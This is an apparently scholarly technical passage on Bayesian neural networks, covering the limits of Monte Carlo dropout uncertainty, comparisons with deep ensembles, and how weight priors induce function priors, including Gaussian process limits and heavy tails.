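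Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived this formula for any average target, not just 2, and checked it by training a model with 500 weights on 3,200 targets averaging 10. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 nearly quadrupled the variance of the passes, from 0.058 to 0.214. Making the targets much noisier raised it only from 0.058 to 0.076 at the lower rate, although noisier data should increase uncertainty about the average.

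Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the same criticism of networks of any architecture. Their lemma concerns a loss that averages over the dataset and adds a regulariser, such as weight decay. Duplicating every example doesn't change this loss, so training finds the same weights and the dropout distribution stays the same. An agent that uses this distribution to decide when to explore would therefore have the same uncertainty whether it had seen its data once or a thousand times.

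They called the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does depend on the regulariser staying fixed, whereas the variational derivation requires halving the weight decay when the data are duplicated. Halving it doesn't help in the one-weight model. If we duplicate ten measurements and halve the weight decay, $m$ rises from 1.82 to 1.90 and dropout's standard deviation rises from 0.55 to 0.57. With fixed weight decay it would have stayed at 0.55. The exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.22, because the duplicates count as new evidence. The fixed regulariser is therefore a weakness of the lemma as a statement about dropout that follows the derivation, but in this model dropout's uncertainty fails to shrink even without that assumption.

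Epistemic uncertainty is less predictable in non-linear networks. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes its fall with more data as a formal requirement that recent work checks by training on growing subsets of the data, and applies this check to its own classifier. For dropout, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty fell with more data in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. This is probably because a classifier's probabilities saturate. Once the network gives a digit a probability near 1 in every pass, the passes can't disagree much, even if the masks disturb the weights as strongly as before. On CIFAR-10, however, epistemic uncertainty dipped in large networks trained on little data, where one would expect it to be highest. Deep ensembles showed the same dip, so the failure is not specific to dropout.

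### Learning the dropout rate

The obvious reply to Osband and colleagues is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, did this by treating the rate as one more setting of $q$ for training to adjust. For a layer with $K$ units, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the fitted weights $M$ and the keep probability is

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert M \rVert^2 - K\,h(p) ,$$

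where $h(p)$ is the mask entropy from the derivation. Once the rate can change, this term pushes it towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The data push the other way, because every data point adds a penalty for the noise that the masks cause. The rate should therefore fall as the dataset grows.

There is a technical obstacle, which is that a mask of zeros and ones has no derivative with respect to $p$. Gal and colleagues replaced each mask value with

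$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. At a small temperature $t$ (0.1 in their code), the result is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it varies smoothly with $p$, so backpropagation works. This is the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

"Concrete Dropout" tested learned dropout rates on noisy measurements of the line $y = 2x + 8$, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the dataset grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated standard deviation of the noise approached its true value of 1. On MNIST the rates also fell with more data, reaching zero in the first two layers.

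So Gal and colleagues answer the objection in its original form, which assumes a fixed rate. Whether the uncertainty shrinks at the right speed is another matter, and the one-weight model is a useful check because we can solve for the best rate exactly. The solution is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2N^2}{N+1} .$$

With ten data points, the learned dropout rate is about one in 80 million, and the passes have a standard deviation of 0.0002, compared with 0.30 for the exact posterior. This happens because $q$ puts probability only on $m$ and 0. Ten measurements of 2 make a weight of 0 very implausible, so training puts almost all the probability on $m$, and $q$ cannot put any on nearby weights such as 1.7 or 2.1.

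With a hundred identical inputs, the entropy term involves a hundred masks, and the result is quite different. The table gives the standard deviation of the output for three dataset sizes.

| Data points | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.1 | Dropout, learned rate | Value of the learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
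| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.08 |

When the dropout rate is learned, the error bar shrinks by a factor of three, while the exact posterior shrinks by a factor of 32. The error bar starts too narrow and ends six times too wide. The rates in the experiment of Gal and colleagues changed about as slowly. In the model with identical inputs, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the spread, while a posterior over a straight line would narrow roughly thirtyfold between 10 and 10,000 points. Their networks could also rearrange their weights, so the spread may have shrunk more than the rates suggest.

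Osband and colleagues replied in a footnote that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference, which seems right. The practical gain is mostly avoiding a search for the rate by hand. On nine small regression datasets, the learned rate had an average rank of 2.44 in log-likelihood, against 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout, and only after a separate step that refitted the noise precision. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, the learned rate fell as the agent gathered experience, but the total reward matched that of a fixed rate of 0.1.

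### Distance from the data

A network trained on data at small and large inputs, with none in between, should be more uncertain in the gap than near the data on either side. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a common kind of dropout network cannot do this. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of its output is a convex function of the input. The variance at any point between two others is therefore no larger than the higher of the variances at those two points.

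The proof takes a few lines. The weights into the hidden units are not random, so unit $i$ receives a fixed linear function $a_i(x)$ of the input and outputs $\max(0, a_i(x))$. Only the output weights are random, and their masks are independent. The variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i m_i^2 \max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

Each term is zero on one side of a threshold and a parabola on the other, which makes it convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

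A network with two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and output weights of 2 computes $2|x|$ without dropout. With dropout at $p = 0.9$, the standard deviation across passes is $0.6|x|$. If the data lie near $-1$ and $1$, the error bar is 0.6 at the data and zero halfway between them. A convex error bar can still grow without limit beyond the outermost data, so a test of extrapolation alone would miss the problem.

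Exact Bayesian linear regression also has convex variance, so Foong and colleagues had to show that the exact posterior of the same network behaves differently. They placed two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space and ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units. They also computed the exact posterior of the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it gets wider. The two results agreed almost perfectly, and both showed markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout's uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at them. The theorem depends only on the family that $q$ belongs to, so neither a better prior nor a better optimiser would fix this.

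Depth can fix this in principle. Foong and colleagues also proved that a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as we like, with some setting of the weights. For independent Gaussian weights, one unit computes the desired mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by a random weight with variance 1. The proof for dropout is similar but takes more work, because dropout cannot make a chosen weight almost deterministic.

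This result fails at any depth if the inputs are also dropped, as the variational derivation requires. With a single input and $p = 0.9$, one pass in ten receives a zero, and the outputs of those passes have the same distribution whatever the input was. If the mean predictions at two inputs differ by $\Delta$, then at least one of the two standard deviations must be $0.16\Delta$ or more, so the network cannot make different predictions at two inputs with arbitrarily low uncertainty at both.

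Even without dropout on the inputs, training did not find the good settings. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through both clusters, for networks of increasing depth. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not help. When they started from settings that already reproduced the reference, further training removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters, so the problem comes partly from the training objective and not only from the approximating family.

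This affected active learning on Naval, a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs whose points form clusters. Each model started with five labelled points and added the point it was most uncertain about 50 times. The Gaussian process reached a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when points were chosen at random. For a dropout network with one hidden layer, choosing by uncertainty gave an error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random points. It helped slightly with three hidden layers (0.38 against 0.43) and made little difference with two or four. The dropout networks missed many clusters because their uncertainty did not fall in the clusters they had already sampled heavily, the same failure as in the one-weight model. On MNIST, however, choosing images by dropout uncertainty had cut the labels needed by more than half. Foong and colleagues expected the gap problem to matter most for inputs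 with few dimensions, where new points often lie between old ones.

Verdoja and Kyrki found a different distortion in small non-linear networks, where the error bar grew with the size of the output. Their formula predicts this, since $m$ is proportional to the average target. If the target in the one-weight model were 20 instead of 2, the dropout standard deviation would be 6 instead of 0.6, although the exact posterior would be as narrow as before. Adding a constant to every target can therefore change how uncertain the model looks. A trainable bias on the output can absorb the constant, but on noisy data whose average was the same everywhere, the network set its weights to zero and stored the average in the bias. Every pass then gave the same answer, so the uncertainty vanished. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since further non-linear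 layers can reduce the effect.

The most direct recent comparison is by Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They drew 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy function of one input, leaving a gap between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The intervals of the first two models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's variance was nearly constant across the range at all three dataset sizes. In a second experiment, with two inputs and a hole in the data, the dropout network again had constant variance and made large errors inside the hole.

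The models were not matched, which limits what this comparison can show about $q$. The dropout network used ReLU units and the sampled network used tanh units, so they had different priors over functions, and the Gaussian process had a third prior. The dropout network also kept the same weight decay of 0.0001 for every dataset size, although the derivation ties this value to $N$. The choice of units probably doesn't explain the missing uncertainty in the gap, because Foong and colleagues used ReLU networks throughout and their sampled posterior still widened in the gap.

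Networks trained from different random seeds gave quite different mean predictions, but each had the same flat variance. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the forward passes of several such networks, the intervals widened in the gap and at the edges, much like those of the Gaussian process. Pooling networks trained without dropout matched the shape even more closely. The useful information came mostly from differences between training runs rather than from the dropout masks.

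### Calibration against deep ensembles

Deep ensembles, which pool networks trained without dropout, are the method that most benchmarks compare with dropout. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the 2017 work that made ensembles popular found them well calibrated, and much better than dropout on inputs unlike the training data. A 2022 comparison found that they also separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty best.

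If a model underestimates the price of one house, we can use the posterior correlations between its predictions at different inputs to work out which other predictions are probably too low. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) ranked seven methods by the quality of these correlations on eight regression datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average rank of 1.82, deep ensembles 1.91 and dropout 4.73, the worst of the seven, although dropout came second on the Naval dataset. Dropout did well on the log-likelihood of individual points, which Gal and Ghahramani used in their original comparison, but that score doesn't measure whether a method gets the correlations right.

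In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) report more recent numbers for images. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the ordinary test images, heavily corrupted versions of them, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The detection score is the chance that the network is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random house number.

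| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout, 4 passes | Deep ensemble, 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Calibration error, ordinary images | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Detection of house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| Training time (minutes) | 15 | 18 | 75 |

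Dropout achieved about half of the ensemble's improvement in calibration on ordinary images and somewhat more than half on corrupted ones, with a quarter of the training time. It did not help detect the house numbers. But Zamyatin and colleagues trained the network without dropout and applied dropout only during prediction, at a rate of 0.1, which they describe as common practice. The variational derivation does not cover that procedure, so the table is a poor test of $q$, though a fair test of the procedure itself. Their results on ordinary and corrupted images closely reproduce those of an influential 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, so the gap between the methods has been stable for years.

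*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives the usual explanation, which is that dropout explores the area around a single peak of the posterior, and its sub-networks make similar mistakes because they share weights. The members of an ensemble can end up at different peaks. The flat variance that Djupskås and colleagues saw within each training run is consistent with this explanation.

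Ensembles are not always better calibrated than dropout. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares the two methods on two models that detect heart murmurs in noisy recordings. The ensemble had the lower calibration error for one model (0.314 against 0.328), and dropout had the lower error for the other (0.210 against 0.222). These differences are small compared with the errors, which are large enough that any of the four confidence estimates would be hard to trust in a clinic.

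The clearest result in dropout's favor is in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), where networks predict the outcome of a simulated car crash from the design of a bumper beam. Dropout with learned rates produced intervals that contained all the true values, while a ten-member ensemble's intervals contained less than half the share they should have. Dropout also needed a tenth of the training computation, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. The benchmark had one component and two design variables, and the paper suggests that the ensemble members might disagree more on a richer problem. Full coverage can also come from intervals wider than necessary, and the paper describes dropout's as conservative.

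*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) offers a reason for such reversals. Ensemble members that have all converged on the same function no longer disagree, so their spread is a poor guide to the remaining errors. Dropout keeps adding noise however well the model has converged. In the study, dropout's variance had a moderate rank correlation with the size of the errors in every setting, between about 0.21 and 0.45, though the ensemble was better when the test data differed strongly from the training data. The persistent noise that makes dropout a bad posterior in the one-weight model can therefore make it a more dependable warning of errors than an overconfident ensemble.

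Ensembles also have a problem with scale. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that in the 2022 comparison, their epistemic uncertainty rose and fell in the right places but was far too small. This error is relatively easy to fix by multiplying every error bar by a single number chosen on held-out data. The same fix can help dropout on average. The raw intervals in the twin-network study had calibration errors of 0.104 and 0.130, and were adjusted on held-out data before use. But a single multiplier cannot make a flat error bar widen in a gap in the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still describes dropout intervals as often overconfident in regions that the training data did not cover.

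Which method looks best also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, on images that many people had labelled. With about fifty labels per image, they could estimate the true class probabilities and hence a model's regret, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Under a Bayesian model with log loss, expected regret equals mutual information, so the mutual information score is supposed to estimate regret.

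Rankings by regret correlated only weakly with the usual rankings. On CIFAR-10 test images, their rank correlation with rankings by detection of unfamiliar images was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training set and 0.04 when they did not, and their correlation with rankings by active learning was 0.18. Paplhám and colleagues also gave an active learner the true regret of every candidate image, which a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would supply. On most of their datasets, choosing images to label by true regret worked worse than choosing them by ordinary scores such as predictive entropy. Good active-learning results with dropout, like those on MNIST, are therefore weak evidence that its mutual information measures what the model doesn't know.

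## What a prior over weights says about functions

Better approximations than dropout exist, but even the exact posterior depends on the prior. The dropout derivation simply assumed an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero for every weight. Unlike the weight in the spring example, a single weight in the middle of a deep network does not correspond to anything measurable. Neal (1994) argued that what matters is the prior over functions that the weight prior implies.

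Any prior over a network's weights induces a prior over functions, as Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) note in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*. This induced function prior is the distribution over functions that results from drawing all the weights from the weight prior and running the network. So everyone who trains with dropout and weight decay has a prior over functions, even if they have never examined it. Arnstad and colleagues think independent Gaussians became the standard weight prior mostly because it is hard to state beliefs about so many interacting weights, and a Gaussian is the simplest choice.

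### Drawing functions from the prior

The induced prior has no formula for most networks, but it is easy to inspect. One draws every weight and bias from its prior, computes the output at a grid of inputs and plots the curve. Each repetition gives another sample function. This requires no data or training.

In *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of his thesis, Gal plotted 20 such functions for each of many networks with one input, four hidden layers and the prior $N(0, 1/l^2)$ on all weights and biases. For ReLU networks and inputs between −2 and 2, the curves had roughly these ranges:

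| Units per hidden layer | Length-scale $l = 1$ | Length-scale $l = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±1,500 | ±0.2 |
| 512 | ±300,000 | ±4 |
| 4,096 | ±15,000,000 | ±150 |

In the largest network, a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight implies outputs in the millions. Most people normalise their targets to have a standard deviation of 1, so this prior does not match what they believe about the outputs.

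Gal found that larger networks gave more erratic functions and that longer length-scales gave smoother ones, except in ReLU networks, where the function's shape hardly changed with $l$. This is because multiplying the input of $\max(0, \cdot)$ by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. In a ReLU network with five weight matrices and no biases, dividing all the weights by 10 therefore divides the function by $10^5$, which is the ratio between the two columns in the last row. So in a ReLU network the "length-scale" mostly sets the height of the function. With $l = 0.1$ and 1,024 units, the curves reached about $10^{11}$, and Gal brought them back to around 1 by giving the output weights a length-scale of $10^{10}$.

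The settings are easier to understand in a network with one hidden layer. Neal (2012), in the lecture notes *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, gave each of the network's four groups of parameters its own standard deviation. The input weights determine how wiggly the function is, and the hidden biases determine the range of inputs over which it wiggles. The output weights set the height of the wiggles, and the output bias moves the whole curve up or down. Neal plotted functions for a network with 100 hidden units, using a standard deviation of 7 for the input weights and 3 for the hidden biases, then multiplied or divided both by five to make the functions rougher or smoother. Someone who knows roughly how their function should look can choose these settings by eye.

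### How the scale grows with width and depth

The large numbers in Gal's plots follow from a short calculation. Take a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, weights from $N(0, 1)$ and no biases. A unit in the first hidden layer receives $\sum_k w_k x_k$, which is Gaussian with variance $\lVert x \rVert^2$. The ReLU removes the negative half of this distribution, so the unit's output has a mean square of $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$. A unit in the second layer adds up 1,000 of these outputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance 1, and therefore receives a value with variance $500\lVert x \rVert^2$. Each later layer multiplies the variance by 500 again, so

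$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = 500^3\,\lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

The standard deviation is about 11,000 times the length of the input.

Outputs of this size are a bigger problem in a classifier, because the softmax function turns differences between outputs into ratios of probabilities. With ten classes and an input of length 1, the largest output exceeds the second largest by about 6,000 on average. A gap of 6,000 makes the second most likely class $e^{-6000}$ times as probable as the most likely one. Nearly every function drawn from this prior therefore assigns almost all the probability to one class before any training.

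The average prediction over many draws is still uniform, because each class is equally likely to win. This average has the highest possible entropy, while each draw has entropy near zero, so the mutual information used with Monte Carlo dropout is close to its maximum. Under this prior, nearly all uncertainty about a label therefore comes from not knowing the weights, and almost none from ambiguity in the image.

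In 2020, researchers tested this prior while looking for the cause of cold posteriors. This is the finding that an artificially sharpened posterior often predicts better than the exact one. They drew the weights of a ResNet-20 from $N(0, 1)$, ran the CIFAR-10 training images through it and averaged the predicted probabilities over the images. For any one draw, the average was concentrated on a few classes, although CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each of its ten classes. When they averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform. So the prior gives no class an advantage for any single image, but it strongly implies that most images share a label, which the average over draws does not show.

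Part of the remedy is to make the variance of the weights depend on the width. If the weights leaving a layer of $K$ units have variance $1/K$, adding $K$ terms no longer increases the variance, and each hidden layer halves it. The table gives the standard deviation of the output for the network with three hidden layers and an input of length 1. The input weights have variance 1 in both cases.

| Units per hidden layer | Variance 1 for all weights | Variance $1/K$ after the first layer |
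|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 354 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 11,180 | 0.35 |

A variance of $2/K$ also cancels the halving, so the scale stays the same at any depth. According to Arnstad and colleagues, people typically make the standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the width. The stronger weight decay for wider layers in Gal and Ghahramani's Gaussian process derivation has the same effect.

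The 2020 experiment also included draws with variances scaled in this way, and single classifiers still predicted nearly the same classes for every image. The scale of the outputs therefore cannot fully explain this behavior, and the covariance between outputs at different inputs also matters.

### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

That covariance can be computed exactly when the layers are very wide. Consider one hidden layer with no biases,

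$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j\,h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \sigma(w_j \cdot x), \qquad v_j \sim N(0,\ c/K),$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. For a fixed input, the terms $v_j h_j(x)$ are independent draws from the same distribution, because every unit's weights are. Each term has mean zero and variance $\frac{c}{K}\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$, so the sum has variance $c\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$ at any width. By the central limit theorem, $f(x)$ becomes Gaussian as $K$ grows.

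For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the pairs $\big(v_j h_j(x),\ v_j h_j(x')\big)$ are also independent draws from one distribution. The central limit theorem for vectors then makes $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ jointly Gaussian, with covariance

$$k(x, x') = c\;\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big] .$$

The same argument works for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. If there are biases, the output bias adds a constant to the covariance, and the average is also taken over the hidden biases. The argument requires hidden outputs with finite variance.

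This was the limit Neal had found in 1994. *Computing with infinite networks*, by C. K. I. Williams (not the Williams who proposed the Laplace prior), called Neal's argument an existence proof because it did not give the covariance function. Williams calculated that function in closed form for certain weight priors and non-linearities, which made it possible to predict with an infinitely wide network using ordinary matrix computations.

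For ReLU units with $N(0, 1)$ input weights, the average also has a closed form. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two input vectors, then

$$k(x, x') = \frac{c}{2\pi}\,\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert x' \rVert\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big) .$$

For perpendicular inputs of length 1 and $c = 1$, the function values each have variance 0.5 and their covariance is 0.16, so their correlation is 0.32.

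Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction. Suppose the values arriving at the units of one layer are independent draws from a Gaussian process with covariance $k^{l-1}$. A unit in the next layer adds up many independent terms again, so it also receives a Gaussian process, with covariance

$$k^{l}(x, x') = c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')\big],$$

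where $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with variances $k^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $k^{l-1}(x',x')$ and covariance $k^{l-1}(x,x')$. The whole network thus reduces to repeating one calculation with three numbers. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting with the first, so that each layer's input is exactly Gaussian before the argument moves on. They also gave a second derivation that does not depend on this order.

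With ReLU units, the recursion gives the outputs for two perpendicular inputs of the same length a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten, tending to 1 as depth grows. Without biases, a very deep ReLU network therefore has a prior under which the function is nearly constant over all inputs of a given length. If the outputs for two different images are this strongly correlated, a randomly drawn classifier will usually put both in the same class, whatever the scale of the weights. This probably explains some of what the ResNet-20 draws showed, though that network has skip connections, which slow the effect.

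### What the limit makes specifiable

A prior that is a Gaussian process can express some ordinary beliefs about a function. Neal's lecture notes show this with hidden units that compute sines and cosines of the input. Let the input weights, which are now frequencies, have the prior $N(0, 1/l^2)$. For one frequency $u$, the products of the hidden outputs at $x$ and $x'$ add up to

$$\sin(ux)\sin(ux') + \cos(ux)\cos(ux') = \cos\big(u(x - x')\big),$$

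and averaging this over the prior for $u$ gives

$$k(x, x') = \eta^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2l^2}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the standard deviation of the function's value at any input.

Here the length-scale $l$ sets the distance over which function values are correlated. The correlation between two values is 0.61 at a distance of $l$, 0.14 at $2l$ and 0.01 at $3l$. Someone who models outdoor temperature (after removing the daily cycle) and expects readings a day apart to be only weakly correlated can set $l$ to twelve hours and $\eta$ to the usual size of the fluctuations. Neal could obtain smooth or Brownian functions, depending on the hidden units and the prior on the input weights. Brownian functions are continuous but so jagged that they have no slope anywhere.

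Lee and colleagues tested the predictions of the infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated the class labels as regression targets, which allowed exact Bayesian inference. The best Gaussian process was consistently competitive with fully connected networks trained by gradient descent, and often better. As the trained networks got wider, their accuracy rose toward that of the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's uncertainty was also strongly correlated with its errors.

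### What the limit loses

In an ordinary network, training changes the hidden units so that they respond to whatever is useful for the task. This does not happen in the infinitely wide limit, where the covariance function is an average over infinitely many random units and is fixed before any data arrive. For a fully connected ReLU network, it depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. If shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes this angle a lot, the model treats the two versions as quite different images, and more labelled examples will not change its measure of similarity.

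The error bars have the same limitation. The predictive variance at a new input $x^*$ is

$$k(x^*, x^*) - k_*^T\,\big(\mathbf{K} + \tfrac{1}{\tau} I\big)^{-1} k_* ,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of covariances between the training inputs and $k_*$ contains their covariances with $x^*$. The measured targets do not appear in this formula. If the measurements are much more erratic than the prior suggested, the error bars stay the same unless someone adjusts the prior's settings.

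Lee and colleagues showed that fixed features can be enough for fully connected networks on small images. Their results are weaker evidence about architectures that work by learning features.

Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, point out two more drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. First, a network's outputs become independent of each other in the limit, although they share all their hidden units. If a network predicts a person's height and body weight, data on height then have no effect on its predictions of body weight. Second, the weights of trained networks tend to be dependent and heavy-tailed (very large values are more common than under a Gaussian), so independent Gaussians describe them badly.

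They study a prior in which all the weights leaving unit $j$ share a random variance $V_j$, so that each weight is $\sqrt{V_j}$ times its own Gaussian draw. Nalisnick and colleagues had found this structure in dropout, where $V_j$ is either zero or a constant. Dropout still has a Gaussian limit. If $V_j$ is $1/K$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variances in a wide layer add up to almost exactly $p$, and the covariance function is fixed again. To avoid this limit, the sum has to stay random however wide the layer is, which happens when most of the $V_j$ are tiny and a few are large, so that a handful of units supply much of the total.

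The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, which is equivalent to drawing a covariance function at random and then drawing a function with that covariance. Apollonio and colleagues derived the posterior for Gaussian noise, assuming that the random covariance matrix is invertible, and gave conditions on the network that guarantee this. The posterior is also a mixture, and its outputs are dependent. The measured values now affect which covariance functions are plausible, so the error bars depend on those values. Neal suggested in 1994 that combining Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors would be most interesting in networks with more than one hidden layer. The new work consists of a theorem and some simulations, and does not show that such priors predict better.

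### Finite networks have heavier tails

Real networks have layers of finite width, so their function prior is only approximately a Gaussian process. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, measured the error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a network has fixed depth and its layers all have width $n$, the joint distribution of its outputs at finitely many inputs approaches the Gaussian limit at a rate of $1/n$, which they showed is the best possible. The posterior approaches its limit at the same rate if the likelihood is bounded and continuous.

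For ReLU networks without biases, the effect of depth can be worked out by hand. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable divided by the square of its average square. It is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for distributions with more extreme values. Given the previous layer, a unit receives a Gaussian value whose variance depends on how large the previous layer's outputs happened to be. Each hidden layer of width $K$ adds a random factor to that variance, and the fluctuations multiply the kurtosis by $1 + 5/K$. With $L$ hidden layers the output has kurtosis

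$$3\,\Big(1 + \frac{5}{K}\Big)^{L} .$$

| Units per hidden layer | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers | 100 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.15 | 4.9 | 394 |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.15 |

How far the prior over functions is from Gaussian depends on the network's ratio of depth to width. The prior is very nearly Gaussian for a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, but far from Gaussian for one with 100 layers of 100 units. Most functions drawn from the deeper network are close to zero, and a few are enormous.

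*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018), by Mariia Vladimirova and co-authors, proves that with independent Gaussian weights, the chance that a unit in layer $\ell$ exceeds a large value $t$ falls off roughly like $\exp(-t^{2/\ell})$, up to constants. The decay is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and slower still in deeper layers. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) introduces the family of distributions behind this result and illustrates the result with a 100-layer ReLU network that narrows from 1,000 units to 10, in which the tails get heavier with depth.

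This rate arises because a path through $\ell$ layers multiplies $\ell$ Gaussian weights. The most likely way for the product to reach $t$ is for each weight to be about $t^{1/\ell}$, which has probability roughly $\exp(-\ell\,t^{2/\ell}/2)$. Four weights have a product of 16 if each is about 2, which has probability roughly $e^{-8}$, while a single standard Gaussian reaches 16 with probability about $e^{-128}$.

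Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) later described these tails more accurately in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*. Neither result determines where the heavy tail begins, and in a wide network it may begin so far out that almost no draws land there. The kurtosis table is therefore a better guide to whether the effect matters for a particular network. The 2018 paper interpreted the heavier tails as a kind of regularisation of whole units, since a heavy-tailed prior keeps most units closer to zero than a lighter-tailed prior with the same variance.

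### Many weights for the same function

It is hard to guess the prior over functions from a prior over weights, partly because different weights can compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how these symmetries divide the space of weights into classes, each containing all the weights that compute one function.

In a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, and there are $50!$ ways to order the units. Flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, as in the earlier tanh network with two weights, which gives another factor of $2^{50}$. So nearly every function the network can compute corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{79}$ different weight settings.

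With an odd activation function such as tanh, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the network's function unchanged. If the prior is also symmetric around zero, the flipped weights have the same posterior density as the originals, so the posterior mean of each of these weights is exactly zero, even when the data determine the function completely. For the same reason, an expert who knew the right function could not say whether the weight from the third input to the seventh unit should be positive.

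ReLU units have a continuous symmetry instead of the sign flip. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the function stays the same. For example, a unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4 computes $4\max(0, x)$, and so does a unit with weights 2 and 2. A standard Gaussian prior gives the pair (2, 2) a density $e^{(17-8)/2} \approx 90$ times higher than the pair (1, 4), because the squared weights add up to 8 for (2, 2) and 17 for (1, 4).

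Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. For two weights with product $\beta$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big) \;\geq\; |w_1 w_2| = |\beta| ,$$

with equality when the two weights have the same size. So the smallest possible penalty for a slope of $\beta$ is $|\beta|$. For someone who only looks for the peak of the posterior, a Gaussian prior on the two weights acts like a Laplace prior on the slope, which tends to make some slopes exactly zero. Few people who choose weight decay intend this.

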